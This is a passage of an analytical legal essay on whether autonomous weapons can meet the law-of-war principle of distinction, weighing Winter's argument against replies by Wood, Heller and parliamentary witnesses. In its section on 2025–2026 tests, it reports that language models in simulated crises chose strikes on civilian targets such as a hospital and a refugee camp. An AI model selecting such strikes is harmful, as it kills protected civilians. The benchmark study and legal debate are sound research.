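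Cases of doubt may still require some balancing. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. On that view, setting the level of certainty required before a weapon fires is a balancing decision. Winter could have made his argument about this narrower decision, although once someone has set the level, it too can be expressed as a limit.

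### Tests of judgement in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, large language models have made it much easier to test something like judgement, because they can read a description of a situation and recommend what to do. In October 2025, Drinkall reported on 90 simulations of an international crisis using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one of these models played six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose actions from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets (such as bridges and power stations) and civilian targets (such as a hospital and a refugee camp).

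LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 per cent. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation respectively, and these strikes became more frequent as the crises went on. Drinkall notes that offering the models so many strikes may have encouraged aggression.

These results are alarming, but the failure differs from the one Winter describes. The list of actions identified the camp as a refugee camp, so the models didn't have to judge what it was. They selected a target that was unlawful as described.

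Models that know the rules can still choose civilian targets. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. GPT-4o tied for first place, although it had chosen civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. One question is about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct option states the rule of proportionality. Another is about the paperwork for a senior officer's financial disclosure. The test measures whether a model can find the right rule, which an officer also needs to do, but not whether it can establish the facts.

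A third test comes closer to applying the law. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. The scenarios involve problems such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the situations that tested compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent, and the small model Llama-3.2-3B in 31.0 per cent. Models that mentioned more of the relevant legal constraints tended to break fewer of them.

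The small models matter because a drone that loses contact with its base must rely on its onboard computer. When the researchers compressed Llama-3.2-3B to save memory, its compliance fell to 7.5 per cent. Even the uncompressed small models took almost 30 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, which is far too slow for many attacks.

The scoring in WARBENCH also calls for some caution. Military lawyers wrote the checklists, but three of the nine AI models under test applied them. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent, so the compliance score covers much more than distinction.

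Still, a result of 92 per cent is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines have hardly any judgement. On written cases, the best models usually apply the law correctly. It is unclear whether they do so as well as people, because all three tests compare models with one another, not with officers. The written scenarios also supply facts that a weapon would have to discover, such as what the person on the ridge is saying into the telephone.

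### Forecasts

Winter expects machines to close this gap within decades, based on two estimates he considers sound. The first comes from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who in 2012 and 2013 asked experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Only 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. The second comes from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who surveyed about 300 experts. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2062, which Walsh used as the title of a book.

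Such dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for an even chance of fully automating every occupation was 2116, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement. In a similar survey a year earlier, the first date was 2060.

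Winter's view that machines have no novel thought also no longer holds in general. AlphaGo had already cast doubt on it in 2016, when it played a move against Lee that surprised professional players. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades. For much intellectual work, the forecasts of 2040 and 2062 now look late, especially 2062.

But mathematics is unusually suited to machines, because a computer can check a proof and a program can fail thousands of times before it succeeds. A weapon that has to determine whether a man is directing mortar fire may have only seconds, incomplete evidence and an enemy trying to mislead it, and nobody may ever find out whether it was right. A machine could carry out most professions well and still be bad at this. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor Walsh asked their experts when machines would be able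 to make such judgements about people in combat.

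## How the article has been cited and answered

Wood cites Winter in three footnotes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. In one, he lists Winter, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots among critics who think a machine cannot read the cues that mark a person as a civilian, a surrendering soldier or a wounded one. In another, he gives Winter's article as an example of work that presents distinction mainly as protection for civilians. In the last, he cites it to support his own claim that machines can match clothing to a uniform. Wood accepts what Winter says about recognition and treats his view of judgement as a common error, but he never discusses how Winter reaches that view.

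Other critics attack the same position without starting from Winter's article. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a law professor at Copenhagen, disputes the idea that only humans can fight lawfully. He opens with the views of Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, and other opponents of these weapons. Most of the replies below therefore answer Winter's conclusion rather than his text.

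### Weapons and their use

The main objection is that the law governs how people attack, whereas Winter applies it to equipment. A rifle can't distinguish a soldier from a nurse, but nobody thinks rifles are unlawful for that reason.

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires. Such a weapon is unlawful in itself. The article also prohibits attacks in which the attacker could aim the weapon at a military objective but doesn't, such as firing a rifle into a crowd. An army has to give up a weapon that is unlawful in itself, but it can keep one that is unlawful only in some uses if its commanders avoid those uses.

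Wood finds an early argument like his own in the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban in 2012. Wood says critics were then careful for a while to separate weapons from their deployment, but were confusing the two again within a few years. Winter cites Schmitt's paper once, on sensors, and his notes never mention article 51(4). Winter's abstract says the weapons' "use in conflict would be unlawful", but he means every use, so he still needs to answer Schmitt.

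Winter's conclusion does not hold when an army sends an autonomous drone against tanks in a desert where no civilians live, unless the crews climb out and surrender. The drone needs to recognise tanks, and Winter accepts that machines recognise things well. His conclusion is stronger if the drone targets soldiers, because some of them will be wounded or trying to surrender even when no civilians are nearby.

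The desert may not stay empty either. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, and a commander who has lost contact with the drone cannot cancel it. So the lawful cases depend on limits on time and area as well as the type of target.

A narrower version of Winter's conclusion would be that armies may not use autonomous weapons against people where the weapon is likely to meet someone whose status it cannot establish, unless it holds fire in those cases. The ICRC draws a similar line. The ICRC lawyer Georgia Hinds, in evidence transcribed in the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people can't control and those that target people. States would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where and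 for how long they operate. Hinds explained that incoming projectiles and enemy equipment have a more stable status than a hospital, which troops might use temporarily as a base. Winter makes the same point about context, but Hinds uses it to separate some autonomous weapons from others.

Hinds, however, was asking for new rules, while even the narrower version of Winter's conclusion claims that existing law already forbids what the ICRC wants states to prohibit. Wood would accept part of that narrower version, since he agrees that sending a particular weapon into a particular place can breach distinction, but he would not accept that a weapon's known tendency to shoot civilians by mistake is enough to establish a breach.

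### Wood's command centre

Wood argues this last point with an invented case. An enemy command centre stands in a city, next to an office building where a few dozen people work. Most people in the centre are soldiers, but there are usually five to ten civilians too, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood assumes, for illustration, that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate.

The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the centre and slightly endanger the office workers, or send in a small drone with a gun. The drone recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably. Wood expects it to kill every soldier and also to shoot three to five civilians who are holding things like mops and telephone receivers, which it mistakes for guns.

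Either attack would stay under the limit of 20. But article 57 also requires attackers to choose the means that minimise incidental harm to civilians, so Wood concludes that the army must use the drone, unless it has a pressing need to save the drone for another mission.

The objection is that the civilians die in different ways. The bomb kills a secretary because she is in the building, whereas the drone picks her out, classifies her as armed and shoots her. Her death from the bomb is incidental, so proportionality governs it. The drone seems to make her the object of attack, which the principle of distinction forbids whatever the military advantage.

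Wood replies that nobody broke the rule, either when the commander launched the drone or when it fired. He says the commander directed the drone at a military objective, just as he would have directed the bomb, which cannot distinguish between people. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence", and Wood argues that a drone carries out a process that a person started, much as a shell follows its trajectory, and so doesn't act. He acknowledges that some scholars, and the International Criminal Court, would say that even the bomb breaches distinction, because the attacker knows it will kill the civilians. He rejects that view because it would reward armies for taking hostages.

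This is a good answer to the claim that the drone is unlawful in itself, but a weaker defence of the commander. Someone gave the drone a description of the people it should shoot, and the commander knows that cleaners with mops will fit it. Heller, who also denies that machines decide anything, says that the decision to kill belongs to whoever determines "which kinds of individuals and objects the machine will target". If Heller is right, the commander has targeted not only the building but also everyone inside who fits the description. Article 57 requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify that those targets are not civilians.

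Wood's example also has two problems. The drone finds the soldiers by their combat dress, so its ability to recognise weapons only adds civilian deaths. Turning that function off would be an obvious precaution, and a commander who left it on would probably breach article 57, which Wood uses to argue for the drone over the bomb. Wood also doesn't explain how the drone would recognise surrender, although it is expected to kill every soldier in the building. He says himself that an autonomous weapon arguably needs some such ability unless the way it is used avoids the problem, as dropping a single bomb does. Sending a drone from room to room does not avoid it.

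A better drone could fix both problems, and if the army would otherwise bomb the command centre, it is hard to argue that it should kill more civilians to keep their deaths incidental. But the drone might also permit an attack that would be ruled out with a bomb. If 30 civilians worked in the command centre, bombing it would exceed Wood's limit of 20. A drone that shot half of them, roughly the proportion in his example, would kill 15 and stay within the limit. Noam Lubell, a law professor at Essex, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that precision weapons can lead armies to carry out strikes that would once have been unlawful because too many civilians would have died.

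### Soldiers as the comparison

Winter considers it intolerable for a machine to make mistakes about whom to attack. Heller replies that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Decades of psychological research show that real people do none of this reliably, least of all in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than soldiers "ever have or ever will", and thinks that compliance requires much less understanding of other people's intentions than critics assume.

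Heller's standard is better, because a rule that allowed no mistakes would also forbid armies to use soldiers. But applying it requires evidence, and there is little on either side. Hinds said that the argument for machines compares a bad decision by a person with "a hypothetically good outcome" from a machine. The recent tests of language models don't settle the question, because they compare models with each other and not with soldiers. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer who appeared with Hinds before the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, suggested comparing machines and soldiers task by task. He said a machine might be much better at identifying a tank or responding to a rocket without being able to do everything a soldier does.

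Average error rates also don't show how errors are distributed. If one soldier mistakes a mop for a rifle, the soldier beside him may notice and correct him. But drones running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. A fleet could have a lower error rate than infantry and still repeat one fatal mistake hundreds of times before anyone corrected it.

Winter and Heller reach different conclusions, but both expect machines that can comply with the law, and they disagree mainly about how good a machine has to be. Hinds further objects that the law makes people responsible for complying with it, and people can answer for their failures. Better machines would not solve this. Heller thinks critics overstate the problem, because humans still choose what the weapon will target.

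### Winter's other writing and his evidence to Parliament

Winter has written several articles on autonomous weapons. In 2018 he published one in the *Groningen Journal of International Law* on whether they can comply with proportionality. Newcastle Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023), a research briefing, also lists a 2022 article by him on their compatibility with the principles of international humanitarian law more generally. He therefore seems to have left proportionality out of the 2020 article because he had already covered it separately.

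According to the briefing, Winter submitted written evidence to the House of Lords committee and took part in an oral evidence session in February 2023. He made much the same argument there as in 2020, but added that AI lacks the reasoning to assess acceptable collateral damage.

The February date is doubtful. According to Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*, the committee was formed on 31 January and did not call for evidence until 6 March. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, described the session on 23 March as "our first public session", and the witnesses that day were Lubell, Hinds and Murray. Winter may have spoken at a private meeting in February, or the briefing may give the wrong month. The inquiry ran until November (UK Parliament, *AI in weapon systems*, 2023) and heard 35 oral witnesses (Drone Wars UK, *Proceed with caution*, 2023).

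Newcastle Law School also says that Winter's evidence led the committee to make specific recommendations on defining autonomous weapons, keeping them under human control, keeping AI out of nuclear command and giving Britain a leading role in regulation. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* shows that the committee did recommend that the government adopt "operational definitions" of fully and partially autonomous weapons. But the committee began by asking its first witnesses about definitions, and Hinds offered the ICRC's. Winter may have influenced the recommendation, but the claim comes from his employer, and the match between his advice and the committee's report doesn't prove it.

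### Weapons in use

Winter's 2020 statement that nobody had yet deployed an independent offensive autonomous weapon was already doubtful under his own definition. Lubell told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that some missiles in use since the 1980s, which home in on radar signals, would fit many current definitions of an autonomous weapon. Wood counts these missiles as autonomous weapons, along with some anti-tank weapons and many loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Winter's statement is easier to defend if he meant something more like a robot soldier, but his definition also covers weapons that are nothing like one.

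Later wars have made the statement harder to defend. Heller wrote in 2023 that forces in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode for offensive purposes within the previous three years, though this doesn't by itself show that operators switched that mode on. He also listed Russia's Lancet drones and Ukraine's Punisher drones, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether either side had used them fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises the missions.

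Ukrainian pilots say they have since flown thousands of combat missions with the Bumblebee, a drone with autonomous features. The drone may not have chosen its targets on those missions. In many such drones, a pilot picks the target and the software steers the last part of the flight, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Winter's definition excludes a drone used this way because a person has selected the target.

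*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that fully autonomous weapons "are not new" and that the spread of modern AI into other military operations is more urgent. It cites reports that Anthropic's Claude was used in the Iran war through the Maven Smart System, a military data platform. Murray had described a similar possibility to the Lords, in which AI identifies a target from intelligence and an ordinary fighter jet attacks it. Such a system falls outside Winter's definition, but his worry about judgement still applies if the officer approving the target has no time to check it.

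### Negotiations in Geneva

Winter did not expect states to agree on a new legal instrument. He went through the options in the Geneva expert group's 2018 report, which ranged from a binding treaty to no further legal measures, and cited an article by Richard Gowan on the "long decline" of international security cooperation.

Seventy states issued a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the United Nations General Assembly in October 2022, though Heller notes that they disagreed about what human control requires. The Assembly then adopted resolutions on the subject, neither of them a treaty, in 2023 and 2024. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) cites both.

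"U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draw up a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

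Winter's prediction could still be right, because states have agreed to write rules but have not decided whether the rules will be binding. If they adopted a treaty and the United States and Russia did not join, the legal limits on those two countries' autonomous weapons would still depend largely on existing law, including the customary rule of distinction.
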